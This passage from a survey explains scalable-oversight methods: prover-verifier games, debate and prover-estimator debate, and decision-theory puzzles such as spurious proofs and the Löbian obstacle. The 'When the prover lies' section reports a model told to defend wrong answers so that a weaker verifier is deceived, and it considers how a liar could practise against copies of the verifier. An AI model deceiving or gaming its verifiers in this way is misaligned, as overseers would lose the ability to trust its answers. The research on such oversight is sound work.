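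Training can also settle into a state where the prover sends meaningless messages and the verifier ignores them, since neither can do better by changing only its own behaviour. For single-message proofs, according to Paradise's slides, the stable outcomes correspond to sound and complete proof systems only if the verifier commits to its strategy first. It then has to prepare for the most misleading prover that could respond, rather than for one prover whose strategy is already fixed.

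Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to language models and school maths problems in 2024. They trained a *helpful* prover to write correct solutions that convinced a less capable verifier, and a *sneaky* prover to write convincing wrong ones. They also trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. Over several rounds of training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also found the helpful prover's solutions easier to check. By contrast, when Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval alone, wrong answers became harder for people to catch.

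Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) showed in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that stable outcomes correspond to valid proof systems only if the players' strategies are limited. Without those limits, either can occur without the other. They also designed games with more messages and more provers. With ideal players, several rounds of questions extend what the verifier can check from NP to PSPACE. Adding a second prover that can't communicate with the first extends it further, to problems whose certificates can be exponentially long, because the verifier can compare the two provers' answers.

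Unlike those ideal verifiers, a trained verifier learns from labelled examples. Developers can therefore measure its average error, but that doesn't establish soundness.

### Models that prove their own answers

Another approach is to write the verifier by hand and train only the prover. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) tested this on computing the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both.

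For 84 and 30, the answer is 6. To prove it, the model also supplies two whole numbers, −1 and 3, which satisfy

$$84 \times (-1) + 30 \times 3 = 6.$$

The verifier checks this sum and confirms that 6 divides both 84 and 30. Any number that divides both must also divide the left side, and therefore 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. The verifier never has to find the answer itself, and it rejects any wrong answer, whichever model supplies it.

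The researchers trained small models of 6.7 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. The models learned by imitating examples of accepted proofs, and one version also saw the intermediate steps of the calculation. Reinforcement learning would have started slowly, because the verifier only accepts or rejects and a new model may never produce an accepted proof.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
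|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.7% |

On 1,000 questions, the last model would give about 986 correct answers and prove 967 of them. A user could rely on those 967 completely. Of the other 33, about 19 would be right and 14 wrong, and the user couldn't tell which were which. The model trained only on answers makes fewer mistakes, but its user can't tell which answers are wrong.

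The method needs a sound verifier for each task, and the imitation training also needs correct proofs. Both are easy to get for common divisors, but neither exists for most questions people ask a language model.

### The cost of being easy to check

Training a model to write checkable solutions can make it worse at solving problems. In Kirchner's experiment, the helpful prover got about 60% of the maths problems right, while a model trained only for correctness got about 80%. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss the *legibility tax*.

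Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid the legibility tax by separating solving from explaining. They first trained a solver, based on Llama-2-7B, solely to get the right answer. They then trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's work for a small verifier without changing the final answer. A sneaky version of the translator learned to argue for wrong answers, so that the verifier would learn to reject them.

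The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right, and the translator's versions were correct on 56.9%. A model trained to solve and explain at the same time got only 22.3%. Kim and Lee note that this model had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which may account for much of the difference.

The experiment shows that a translator can preserve accuracy. The translator's solutions also generally became shorter and better structured, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether they help human readers. An explanation written afterwards may also differ from the reasoning that produced the answer. This difference matters if the reader wants to know how the solver works, but not if they only need a valid argument they can check.

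### Questioning language models without training them

*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) tested whether questioning helps with existing language models. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five smaller claims. A second model, the verifier, can accept the answer, reject it, or challenge the claim that looks weakest. The prover can then defend the claim or change its answer. If the verifier still hasn't decided after 12 turns, the answer counts as rejected.

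The researchers treated an answer as reliable only if the verifier accepted it and the prover had never changed it. In the later paper *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) calculated how often right and wrong first answers met both conditions. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 questions from the science test GPQA, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which tests expert knowledge in many fields.

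| Questions | Prover | Verifier | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 15% (7 of 47) |
| GPQA | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 54% | 4% (2 of 45) |
| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57% | 3 of 8 |
| HLE | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25% | 32% |
| HLE | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 37% |

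Haiku was a useful verifier on GPQA, but on HLE it accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it could partly evaluate and accepted those it couldn't evaluate at all.

The GPQA result for Sonnet and Haiku is less certain than it appears in the table, because the two papers give different figures. Sedoc and colleagues report that Haiku accepted 77% of the answers and that 84% of those were right. Zhang and colleagues report that it accepted 55% and that 94% of those were right.

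As a simple alternative to questioning, Sedoc and colleagues asked Sonnet each GPQA question eight times and kept an answer only when all eight agreed. This kept 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those answers were right. A stricter version of the questioning method, in which the verifier had to make at least one challenge, kept 65%, with 89.9% right. It used about six model calls per question instead of eight. The two methods caught different mistakes, though, and on the 107 questions where both approved an answer, 96% of the answers were right.

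### When the prover lies

Provers in those experiments defended their own best answers. To test deliberate deception, Zhang and colleagues gave Sonnet the correct answer to each of the 198 GPQA questions and told it to defend a wrong one. Haiku acted as verifier and wasn't told about the instruction.

When the researchers told Sonnet only to choose a plausible wrong answer and argue for it, Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 answers, or 6%. In another run, they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence. Haiku then accepted 18, or 9%. The difference could be due to chance.

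Both rates are lower than the 15% of honest mistakes that Haiku accepted, but probably not because lies are easier to catch. Sonnet made its honest mistakes on questions that were hard for it, and probably for Haiku too, whereas it had to lie about all 198 questions, including easy ones. A prover that could choose when to lie would presumably pick the questions where the verifier was weakest.

A prover could also practise on its own copy of Haiku. If it tried 20 different defences of the same wrong answer, each with an independent 9% chance of success, there would be an 85% chance that at least one worked. The 6% and 9% figures describe one model following two sets of instructions, so they don't limit what a cleverer prover could achieve. In the graph test, by contrast, the limit of 1/2 applies to every prover.

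### Questions that catch every lie

Zhang and colleagues also worked out what a person would need to get a real guarantee from questioning an AI. Each check needs a known upper limit, $q$, on the chance that a false claim passes it, whatever the prover answers. If the person carries out a check correctly with probability at least $c$, a false claim passes with probability at most

$$\bar q = 1 - c(1 - q).$$

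If this limit holds in every round, a false claim passes $n$ checks with probability at most $\bar q^{\,n}$.

For example, suppose an AI claims that a conference schedule meets 100 requirements, such as never giving a speaker two talks at once. The organiser picks requirements at random and checks them against the records. If the schedule breaks one requirement, a random check misses it 99% of the time, so $q$ is 0.99. With $c$ at 0.9, $\bar q$ is 0.991, and the organiser needs 332 passed checks to reduce the chance of accepting a bad schedule to 5%. Checking all 100 requirements twice would be less work.

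Random checks work much better when even a small error would change the answers to many of the verifier's possible questions. Suppose an AI multiplies two large tables of numbers, $A$ and $B$, and claims that the product is $C$. If one entry in a million is wrong, checking a few random entries will almost never find it. Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a better test, which picks a random column $r$ of zeros and ones and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. If $C$ contains any error, the two results differ at least half the time. Five such tests, carried out correctly, leave at most about a 3% chance of accepting a wrong product. The method for counting a formula's solutions uses the same idea, since a false polynomial differs from the true one almost everywhere.

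Nobody has comparable questions for most language model outputs. A verifier can ask why an alignment proposal would work, but there is no known limit on how often a skilled liar could satisfy it. Asking more questions may still help, but each one won't necessarily halve the chance of error.

### Letting another AI find the flaw

A verifier that doesn't know what to ask can let a second prover choose the questions. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges the winner. According to *AI safety via debate*, a polynomial-time judge can settle only questions in NP by examining an answer directly, but can settle any question in PSPACE by judging a debate in which both sides play perfectly.

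The opponent supplies what the judge is missing, such as an input on which a flawed program fails.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how this could work for a large change to a program. The critic claims that a function returns the wrong value. The change's author traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes one step that uses a software library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the program uses a different version. The judge now only has to look up the version number.

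The judge therefore sees only a small part of the full argument. If each claim rests on ten smaller ones and the debate goes six levels deep, there are a million claims at the bottom, and the judge checks one of them.

### Obfuscated arguments

The critic in this example knew which step was wrong, but a critic can't always tell. In 2020 Beth Barnes described the problem of *obfuscated arguments*, in which a dishonest debater splits a false claim into parts so that both sides know one part is wrong but neither can tell which.

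Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows both debaters that the claim is false but doesn't reveal the factors. The dishonest debater divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Nine of these claims are true. To find the false one, the honest debater would have to factor the number, which is impractical if factoring is as hard as cryptographers have long assumed. If it picks a range at random instead, it has a 90% chance of picking a true claim and losing.

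Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments arose naturally in earlier debate experiments, so they aren't only a theoretical worry.

Debaters can avoid the problem by writing out the whole argument. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses a version in which one debater reports every step of a computation and the other can interrupt to dispute any step. The verifier settles the disputed step with the help of human judgement. Both debaters need only polynomial time, and the verifier needs few human judgements. But someone has to produce the full argument first, which for a large program would mean documenting why every part works in enough detail to answer any reasonable objection.

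### The prover-estimator protocol

Brown-Cohen and colleagues wanted to keep the short debates without rewarding obfuscation. In their protocol, a prover, Alice, splits a claim into smaller claims. An estimator, Bob, gives the probability that each one is true, but doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. The next round is about that claim, and at the end a human judges a single small claim.

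Alice's reward in the final round is

$$s\,(z - p),$$

where $p$ is Bob's probability and $z$ is 1 if the human judges the claim to be true and 0 otherwise. The sign $s$ is +1 if Alice said that $p$ was too low, −1 if she said it was too high, and 0 if she said it was about right. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. In earlier rounds, Alice earns a similar reward for finding inconsistencies between Bob's probability for a claim and his probabilities for its parts.

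In the prime-number example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and give each a 90% chance of being true, which leaves no chance that the number is prime. Alice can gain on average only if she finds a claim for which she can tell whether 90% is too high or too low. If she picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing. Alice therefore loses if neither side can find the flaw, whereas in the older form of debate Bob lost.

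The main theorem shows that Bob can do this against any dishonest prover, on average over the questions, with computation comparable to the prover's. An honest prover can also win, provided two assumptions hold:

- **Provability.** Alice must be able to answer all the smaller questions that her argument raises.
- **Stability.** The conclusion mustn't depend too delicately on any of the smaller claims. An argument is $\rho$-stable if giving every smaller claim at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong changes the conclusion with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$.

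Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, and the claim is that a majority do. Overturning that majority means reversing a quarter of the favourable studies, so $\rho$ is 4. A ten-step argument that fails if any step is wrong has a $\rho$ of 10. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion could be wrong up to 10% of the time.

The protocol stops a dishonest prover even without stability, but an honest prover can then lose too, because Bob can defeat a correct but delicate argument by giving its parts slightly low probabilities. The protocol therefore suits claims with several independent lines of evidence better than long chains of reasoning in which every step matters.

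Bob can also need a great deal of computation. The bound on his computation grows roughly eightfold with each additional claim Alice makes in a round, because he must consider every combination of true and false claims. This limits how much independent evidence she can offer at once. The difference in reward between honest and dishonest provers also shrinks with each level of the debate. An honest prover is guaranteed an expected reward of only $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of levels. With $\rho$ at 4 and five levels, this is 1/4,096. Bob's remaining errors must be smaller than this, and his computation grows with the inverse square of the error he allows.

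The original 2025 proof defined stability in a way that didn't support the main theorem. Three new co-authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

### Does debate work in practice?

In earlier experiments with language models, debate helped most when the debaters could see a passage that the judge couldn't, and part of the benefit came from quoting the right evidence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a harder case in which the judge saw everything.

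A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a second copy, acting as critic, could agree or disagree with it. Neither copy had to defend something it thought was false. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared this with *consultancy*, in which the proposer argues for its solution without a critic. They scored the judge out of 100, giving equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

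| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The two small changes could be due to chance. In the other three cases, the judge's false-positive rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected correct solutions about as often as before. Critics helped when they were better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked what they pointed out, such as an input on which the program failed. In the two pairings that didn't benefit, the critic was no better at this than the judge. The judge also did less checking of its own after a critic had given its opinion,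 and counted that opinion as evidence.

Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, and a single critique gave most of the benefit with less computation. This is encouraging for anyone who wants an efficient way to check code, but the experiment is a weak test of debate as a defence against deception, because the critics were trying to be right and nobody had trained the proposers to mislead the judge. The explanation for when critics help is also tentative, since it rests on only five pairings.

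The two sides can also work together. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), models look for the source of their disagreement and try to settle it, and the weak judge then checks the conclusion they agree on. The paper reports better results than with standard debate. The method depends on the models not sharing a mistake or an intent to deceive, because once they agree, neither will point out the error to the judge.

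Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained models to play the prover-estimator game. Both roles started from Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, and the debates were about long reading passages. Larger language models stood in for the human judge. Training didn't produce truthful debates. Either the provers learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, or the debates became uninformative.

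Guan and Hou conclude that a game whose best strategies are honest doesn't necessarily lead models to learn those strategies. Their experiment is weak evidence against the protocol, because one-billion-parameter models may be unable to play it well. Some of the untrained estimator's answers weren't valid probabilities. Guan and Hou also changed the rewards, training the estimator to match the larger models' verdicts instead of to play against the prover. But their general point holds for larger models too, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorems describe the game's equilibria and don't show that ordinary training will reach one.

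## Can a valid proof lead an agent to a bad choice?

A valid proof can lead an agent to a bad choice if the proof is about the agent's own actions. If an agent acts on proofs about which action is best, some statements about its actions are true only because it acts on those proofs, whereas Fermat's Last Theorem is true whatever the reader of its proof does. Decision theorists, who study how an agent should choose, call a proof of such a statement about the agent's actions *spurious*. Most of their work on this problem concerns imaginary agents that reason entirely in formal logic, so the results are theorems about short programs, not experiments on real systems.

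### An agent that checks a proof before acting

In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), Fallenstein and Soares describe how an agent could take advice from a program it doesn't trust. They call this design the *suggester-verifier architecture*.

The agent has a *fallback policy*, which gives a default action for each situation, such as doing nothing. A second program, the *suggester*, looks for something better. When the agent makes an observation $o$, the suggester offers an action $a$ with a formal proof that

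$$EU(o, a) \ge EU(o, \text{fallback}(o)).$$

$EU$ is expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The inequality is the *target theorem*. The agent checks the proof, then takes action $a$ if the proof is valid and the fallback action if it is not. The agent needs a definition of $EU$ but doesn't have to calculate its value.

If everything the proof system proves is true, this agent should never do worse than its fallback, because it takes another action only if that action provably has at least as much expected utility. Suppose the fallback has an expected utility of 3 and the other actions have 5, 10 and −100. A hostile suggester can't get the agent to take the last one, because its target theorem is false and has no proof. But the suggester can offer the action with 5 and leave out the one with 10, because the target theorem only compares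 an action with the fallback.

The design closely resembles the *Gödel machine*, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical self-improving program. A Gödel machine rewrites its own code only if it has a proof that the rewrite is better than continuing unchanged. Its fallback is therefore to remain a Gödel machine, which makes the target theorem very hard to prove.

The guarantee also requires $EU$ to give the right value for actions the agent doesn't take. Spurious proofs become possible when an agent has no such definition of $EU$ and must work out the value of its actions from the code of a world that contains the agent.

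### Löb's theorem

Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. Write $\Box P$ for "$P$ has a proof in PA". Martin Löb proved in 1955 that

$$\text{if PA proves } \Box P \to P, \text{ then PA proves } P.$$

The statement $\Box P \to P$ means that if $P$ has a proof, then $P$ is true. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove this harmless-looking statement only when it can also prove $P$. For example, let $P$ be "0 = 1". Since 0 doesn't equal 1, $\Box P \to P$ then means that "0 = 1" has no proof, which is to say that PA is consistent. If PA could prove that, it would also prove that 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

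The usual proof of Löb's theorem starts by constructing a self-referential statement $L$ that PA proves equivalent to $\Box L \to P$.

1. Suppose $L$ has a proof. Then $\Box L \to P$ has one too. PA can also confirm that $L$ has a proof, so $\Box L$ has a proof. Together these give a proof of $P$. PA can follow this reasoning, so it proves $\Box L \to \Box P$.
2. PA proves $\Box P \to P$ by assumption, so it proves $\Box L \to P$.
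3. That is equivalent to $L$, so PA has now proved $L$. It can confirm this, so it also proves $\Box L$.
4. From $\Box L$ and $\Box L \to P$, PA proves $P$.

Löb's theorem can be used to prove a statement by showing that a proof of it would make it true. This works for statements about programs that look for proofs and act on them. It doesn't help with most of mathematics, because finding a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, for example, wouldn't affect which numbers are prime.

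### A proof that is true because the agent obeys it

In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Vladimir Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, used Löb's theorem to construct an agent that is misled by a valid proof. The agent knows the program of its small world. This world gives the agent 5 if it takes action 1 and 10 if it does anything else, so the agent should take action 2.

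The agent accepts advice from a proof supplier. Write $A$ for the action the agent takes after hearing from the supplier, and $U$ for the payoff. The agent takes action $a$ if the supplier gives it a valid proof that, for some amount $u$,

$$(A = a \to U = u) \ \text{ and } \ (A \ne a \to U \le u).$$

This seems to mean that $a$ is the best action, because it yields $u$ and no other action yields more. If the agent receives no such proof, it decides for itself.

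The supplier goes through all possible proofs in order, but it only accepts a proof of one statement, $X$:

$$(A = 1 \to U = 5) \ \text{ and } \ (A \ne 1 \to U \le 5).$$

$X$ looks false, since action 2 pays 10. But it has a proof:

1. Suppose $X$ has a proof. The supplier tries every possible proof, so it eventually finds one of $X$ and gives it to the agent.
2. The agent checks the proof, which is valid, and takes action 1.
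3. The world pays 5, so the first half of $X$ is true.
4. The second half is also true. In ordinary logic, an if-statement is false only when its condition is true and its conclusion is false. Here the condition, that the agent doesn't take action 1, is false.
5. So if $X$ has a proof, $X$ is true. This reasoning only traces what the programs do, so PA can carry it out and prove $\Box X \to X$.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves $X$.

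The supplier therefore finds a proof of $X$, and the agent obeys it and gets 5 instead of 10.

The checker makes no logical error, since the proof is valid and $X$ is true. But the agent's designer wanted a proof that any other action *would have* yielded at most 5, and $X$ doesn't imply that. Its second half is true of any agent that takes action 1, whatever the other actions would have yielded. As with the misstated version of Goldbach's conjecture, a valid proof establishes a weaker statement than the one wanted. Here, though, the proof exists only because the agent would act on it. If the agent ignored the supplier and took action 2, $X$ would be false and have no proof.

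The supplier could have chosen any action. If action 3 cost the agent a million dollars, the same reasoning would still give a valid proof that it was best. Checking the proof with a second kernel wouldn't help, because a correct kernel should accept it.

### Why not leave the agent out of the proof?

The agent could avoid the problem by treating its action as an unknown input to the world's program. It would work out what the program returns for input 1 and for input 2, without using any facts about itself. In *UDT with known search order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) accepts that this kind of calculation would value the actions correctly in simple worlds.

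Choosing well is harder when the world contains other copies of the agent. In *Newcomb's problem*, the agent can take only a closed box, or both that box and an open one that contains \$1,000. A predictor has already run a copy of the agent's program and put \$1 million in the closed box only if the copy took that box alone. An agent that treats the copy's choice as fixed will take both boxes and get \$1,000. An agent that knows the copy must make the same choice it does will take only the closed box and get \$1 million.

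The designer could mark every copy of the agent in the world's program, but researchers want agents that can recognise their copies by logical deduction. *Updateless decision theory* (UDT), the theory in the title of Slepnev's post, was an attempt to design them. These agents have to reason about what follows if their own program returns a certain action, which makes them vulnerable to spurious proofs.

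### Why the order of the search matters

Vladimir Nesov commented that the danger in this example arises because the agent acts on what the supplier finds and the supplier ignores ordinary proofs. The ordinary proof that action 2 is best is very short, because the world's program never returns more than 10 and action 2 returns exactly 10. A supplier that accepted proofs about any action and took the shortest first would probably find this proof long before a spurious one, which has to describe the agent, the supplier and the argument from Löb's theorem.

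Such a supplier also invalidates the spurious argument. Even if $X$ had a proof, the supplier might find the proof for action 2 first, so it would no longer follow that the agent would take action 1.

Searching in order of length is safer, but a small change can bring the problem back. Suppose the world runs a long calculation before paying the 10. The ordinary proof for action 2 then has to include the steps of that calculation, while the spurious proof for action 1 doesn't need them and stays about the same length. To save time, a designer might have the program look first at actions that are likely to have shorter proofs. It would then start with action 1 and could find the spurious proof, although nobody meant to mislead the agent. If the long calculation ended in a payment of 0 instead, the same program could choose the right action because of a spurious proof, and a test of its choices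 wouldn't reveal the fault.

One commenter asked whether someone could design a world that misleads even an agent that takes the shortest proof of any kind. cousin_it didn't know. Another commenter tried several constructions, but the discussion ended without an agreed answer.

An agent that finds all its own proofs can also make a bad choice. Benson-Tilsen analysed an agent with an *oracle*, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether a given statement has a proof. For each action, the agent checks the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one for which "if I take this action, I get this payoff" has a proof. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff.

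Suppose an agent gets 5 for action 1 and 10 for action 2. When it searches for proofs of what each action gets it, it happens to try 5 first for action 1 and 0 first for action 2. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take action 2, it would also prove "if I take action 2, I get 0", because the condition would be false. The agent would then record 5 for action 1 and 0 for action 2, and take action 1. So if PA proves that the agent doesn't take action 2, the agent doesn't take it, and by Löb's theorem PA does prove this. The agent gets 5 instead of 10, even though no outside supplier gave it the proof.

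Benson-Tilsen proved that starting with the highest possible payoff for every action is the only search order that guarantees agents of this kind the best result in every world. With this order, if the agent in the example proved that it doesn't take action 2, it would record 10 for that action and take it, so the spurious argument fails.

### Acting against proofs about oneself

Nesov had proposed a more direct remedy. Before considering payoffs, the agent looks for a proof that it won't take a certain action. If it finds one, it takes that action immediately. Researchers call this the *chicken rule*, after the game in which two drivers race towards each other to see who swerves.

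If the proof system is sound, the agent never has to use the rule, because using it would make a proved statement false. Having the rule is enough to prevent the agent from proving that it won't take an action, so it can't dismiss an action on the basis of such a proof.

Real agents don't have oracles and can't search forever. In *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (2012), written about two weeks before Slepnev's example, Nesov worked out a version for limited searches. Suppose the ordinary proofs about payoffs have at most 1,000 characters, and one of them shows that action 2 yields 10. If a spurious proof, also within that limit, showed that action 2 yields 0, the two together would prove in a little over 2,000 characters that the agent doesn't take action 2. An agent that applies the chicken rule to all proofs up to this combined length is therefore safe from spurious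 proofs of up to 1,000 characters.

This protection takes a lot of computation, because doubling the length of the proofs roughly squares the number of texts the agent has to check. The designer also has to know the limit of 1,000 characters in advance. A commenter pointed out that the length of the search is part of the agent's own program, so a longer search could make the ordinary proofs longer too. Nesov agreed that this was possible, though it doesn't happen in his example.

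The chicken rule also makes the agent harder to predict, which can be a disadvantage when it needs others to cooperate. Nesov suggests that the agent hide only its final choice. Others could still prove what follows if it cooperates, and that can be enough for an agreement.

Benson-Tilsen adds that the agent seems to be sabotaging its self-knowledge. An agent that can edit its code might not keep the rule. The rule is also harder to apply to agents that reason with probabilities.

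Another suggestion was to give the agent a tiny chance of acting at random, so that no action is impossible. In reply, cousin_it said this doesn't work well when the world contains copies of the agent. If the agent and its copy use the same random numbers, the designer has in effect told the agent where the copy is. If their random numbers are independent, the agent can't learn anything about what the copy will do from a random change in its own action.

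### The troll bridge

In *Troll Bridge*, Abram Demski uses a result by Sam Eisenstat to show that agents protected against spurious proofs can still reason strangely. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA, the agent's proof system, is inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up is worth −10, and staying off the bridge is worth 0. Almost every mathematician believes that PA is consistent, so crossing should be safe.

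The agent looks for the highest payoff it can prove for each action. It reasons as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing leads to −10, and the agent crosses anyway.
2. According to its program, it crosses only if it has also proved that crossing leads to 10 or 0.
3. Since it does cross, −10 would have to equal 10 or 0, so PA is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does lead to −10.
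5. So if there is a proof that crossing leads to −10, then crossing leads to −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing leads to −10.

The agent doesn't cross the bridge. That choice is defensible for an agent that acts only on proofs, because it can't prove that PA is consistent. But the agent is certain that the bridge would explode if it crossed, when one would expect it to be unsure.

In a version with probabilities, the agent makes a clear mistake. It maximises expected utility, but a form of the chicken rule makes it cross if it assigns crossing a probability of zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses for that reason. If the agent thought crossing had a 1% chance of causing an explosion, the expected utility of crossing would be 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. But a similar argument makes it certain of an explosion, so it refuses to cross. It would refuse even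 if the explosion reduced its utility by only 0.000001.

Experience doesn't necessarily help. An agent that learns from experience and also looks for proofs might cross safely many times, earning 10 each time, then find the argument from Löb's theorem and stop crossing.

One commenter thought the agent's reasoning was sane, because crossing would mean the agent had proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. Demski replied that an agent should work out the consequences of an action before deciding that taking it would be insane. Suppose a chess player assumes that only a mad person would make a certain move, and that a mad person would play the rest of the game badly. That player will never find out whether the move is good.

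The troll is artificial, and Demski says such cases aren't among his main concerns. They matter mainly as a test of theories about what would happen if an agent acted differently. Demski considers ordinary spurious proofs much more common, so he doesn't recommend simply dropping the chicken rule. A full solution would need a better theory of these counterfactuals, and nobody had one when he wrote the post.

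### Can an agent trust its successor?

Proofs about an agent's own future cause a different problem. Suppose a suggester-verifier agent can replace itself with a faster version that uses the same proof system. To approve the change, it must prove that

$$\text{value of switching} \ \ge \ \text{value of current fallback}.$$

Suppose the current fallback is worth 3, and switching would be worth 4 if the successor always used its own fallback. The agent then only has to prove that the successor will never do worse than its own fallback.

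A person can see why this should be true. The successor either uses its fallback or has a valid proof that another action is at least as good. But to use this argument, the agent must prove that whatever its successor proves is true. If both use the same proof system $T$, then $T$ has to prove

$$\Box_T\, \varphi \to \varphi$$

for every relevant statement $\varphi$, where $\Box_T$ means "has a proof in $T$". By Löb's theorem, $T$ would then prove all of those statements, including that every possible action is at least as good as the fallback. In other words, it would prove that the fallback was the worst possible choice, whether or not that was true.

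If $T$ is a standard theory such as ZFC (the usual axioms of set theory), the agent can't complete this argument, so it can't approve even an obviously safe successor, such as the same program running on a faster computer. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and called it the *Löbian obstacle*.

Gödel machines face this problem too, and they also have trouble evaluating the alternative to a rewrite. A Gödel machine that doesn't rewrite itself stays a Gödel machine, and it can't prove that its own proof system is consistent. An inconsistent system can prove anything, so the machine can't rule out that staying unchanged would lead it to accept an invalid argument for a policy that happens to be the best possible one. It therefore can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is.

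### The procrastination paradox

The designer could add an axiom that whatever the successor proves is true. Fallenstein and Soares show how this can go wrong, using an agent whose only goal is for someone to press a button eventually. At each step, the agent can press the button or wait, and waiting leaves it in exactly the same situation at the next step.

In the *procrastination paradox*, an agent must eventually press a button. It reasons that if it waits now, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that waiting again is fine. Since that proof would be correct, the agent concludes that the button will get pressed either way and that it can safely wait. It reasons the same way at every later step, so it never presses the button.

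A small penalty for delay would block this particular argument, because waiting would no longer be as good as pressing. But the axiom would still make the system inconsistent. A system that assumes everything it proves is true can prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that. An inconsistent system can prove any statement, including that waiting is best despite the penalty.

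The paradox arises whenever an agent trusts its successor's reasoning too much, regardless of the details of formal proofs. Fallenstein found almost the same problem in a system that Christiano and colleagues had designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle by using probabilities. An agent that uses ZFC, by contrast, can't justify waiting and presses the button. The same limit stops it from approving safe successors and from putting off its task forever, so a good solution has to allow the first without allowing the second.

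### Partial solutions

The simplest approach is to give each successor a weaker proof system. Let $T_0$ be ZFC, and let each $T_{n+1}$ be $T_n$ plus the axiom that everything $T_n$ proves is true. An agent that uses $T_7$ can trust a successor that uses $T_6$, which can trust one that uses $T_5$. After seven replacements, the agent uses ZFC and can't approve another successor this way.

Fallenstein found a sequence that never runs out. Each system in it is sound, and each can prove that the next one is right about statements of a certain form:

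$$\forall \ell \ \psi(\ell), \quad \text{where a computer can check } \psi(\ell) \text{ for each } \ell.$$

In a world that a computer can simulate, a safety requirement can take the form "for every $\ell$, the AI doesn't destroy the world in its first $\ell$ steps". Fallenstein and Soares explain how to express some comparisons of total reward in this "for every $\ell$" form too, provided that later rewards count for less and their possible total is finite. The agent can then approve successors indefinitely.

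Because of the restriction, the result doesn't cover some goals, including the one in the procrastination paradox. "Someone eventually presses the button" requires only that some step has a certain property, not that every step does.

In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport instead studied agents that weigh probabilities and don't need proofs, and looked for conditions under which such an agent has no reason to modify itself. Stuart Armstrong had pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning.

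The simplest result is for an agent that chooses its responses to all possible observations at once. If the outcome depends only on its behaviour, the agent gains nothing by rewriting its code, because it could have chosen the same behaviour from the start. But this agent isn't really trusting its future self, because it has already decided everything that self will do.

A second result covers an agent that decides each response separately and doesn't know in advance what it will choose. This result needs much stronger assumptions. Each self-modification can change only one other response, and the agent must value its future choice at least as highly as if it already knew the best action. Demski and colleagues compare the latter assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They present their results as preliminary sketches and say that the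 theory is far from yielding practical advice about AI safety.

### Agents with limited time

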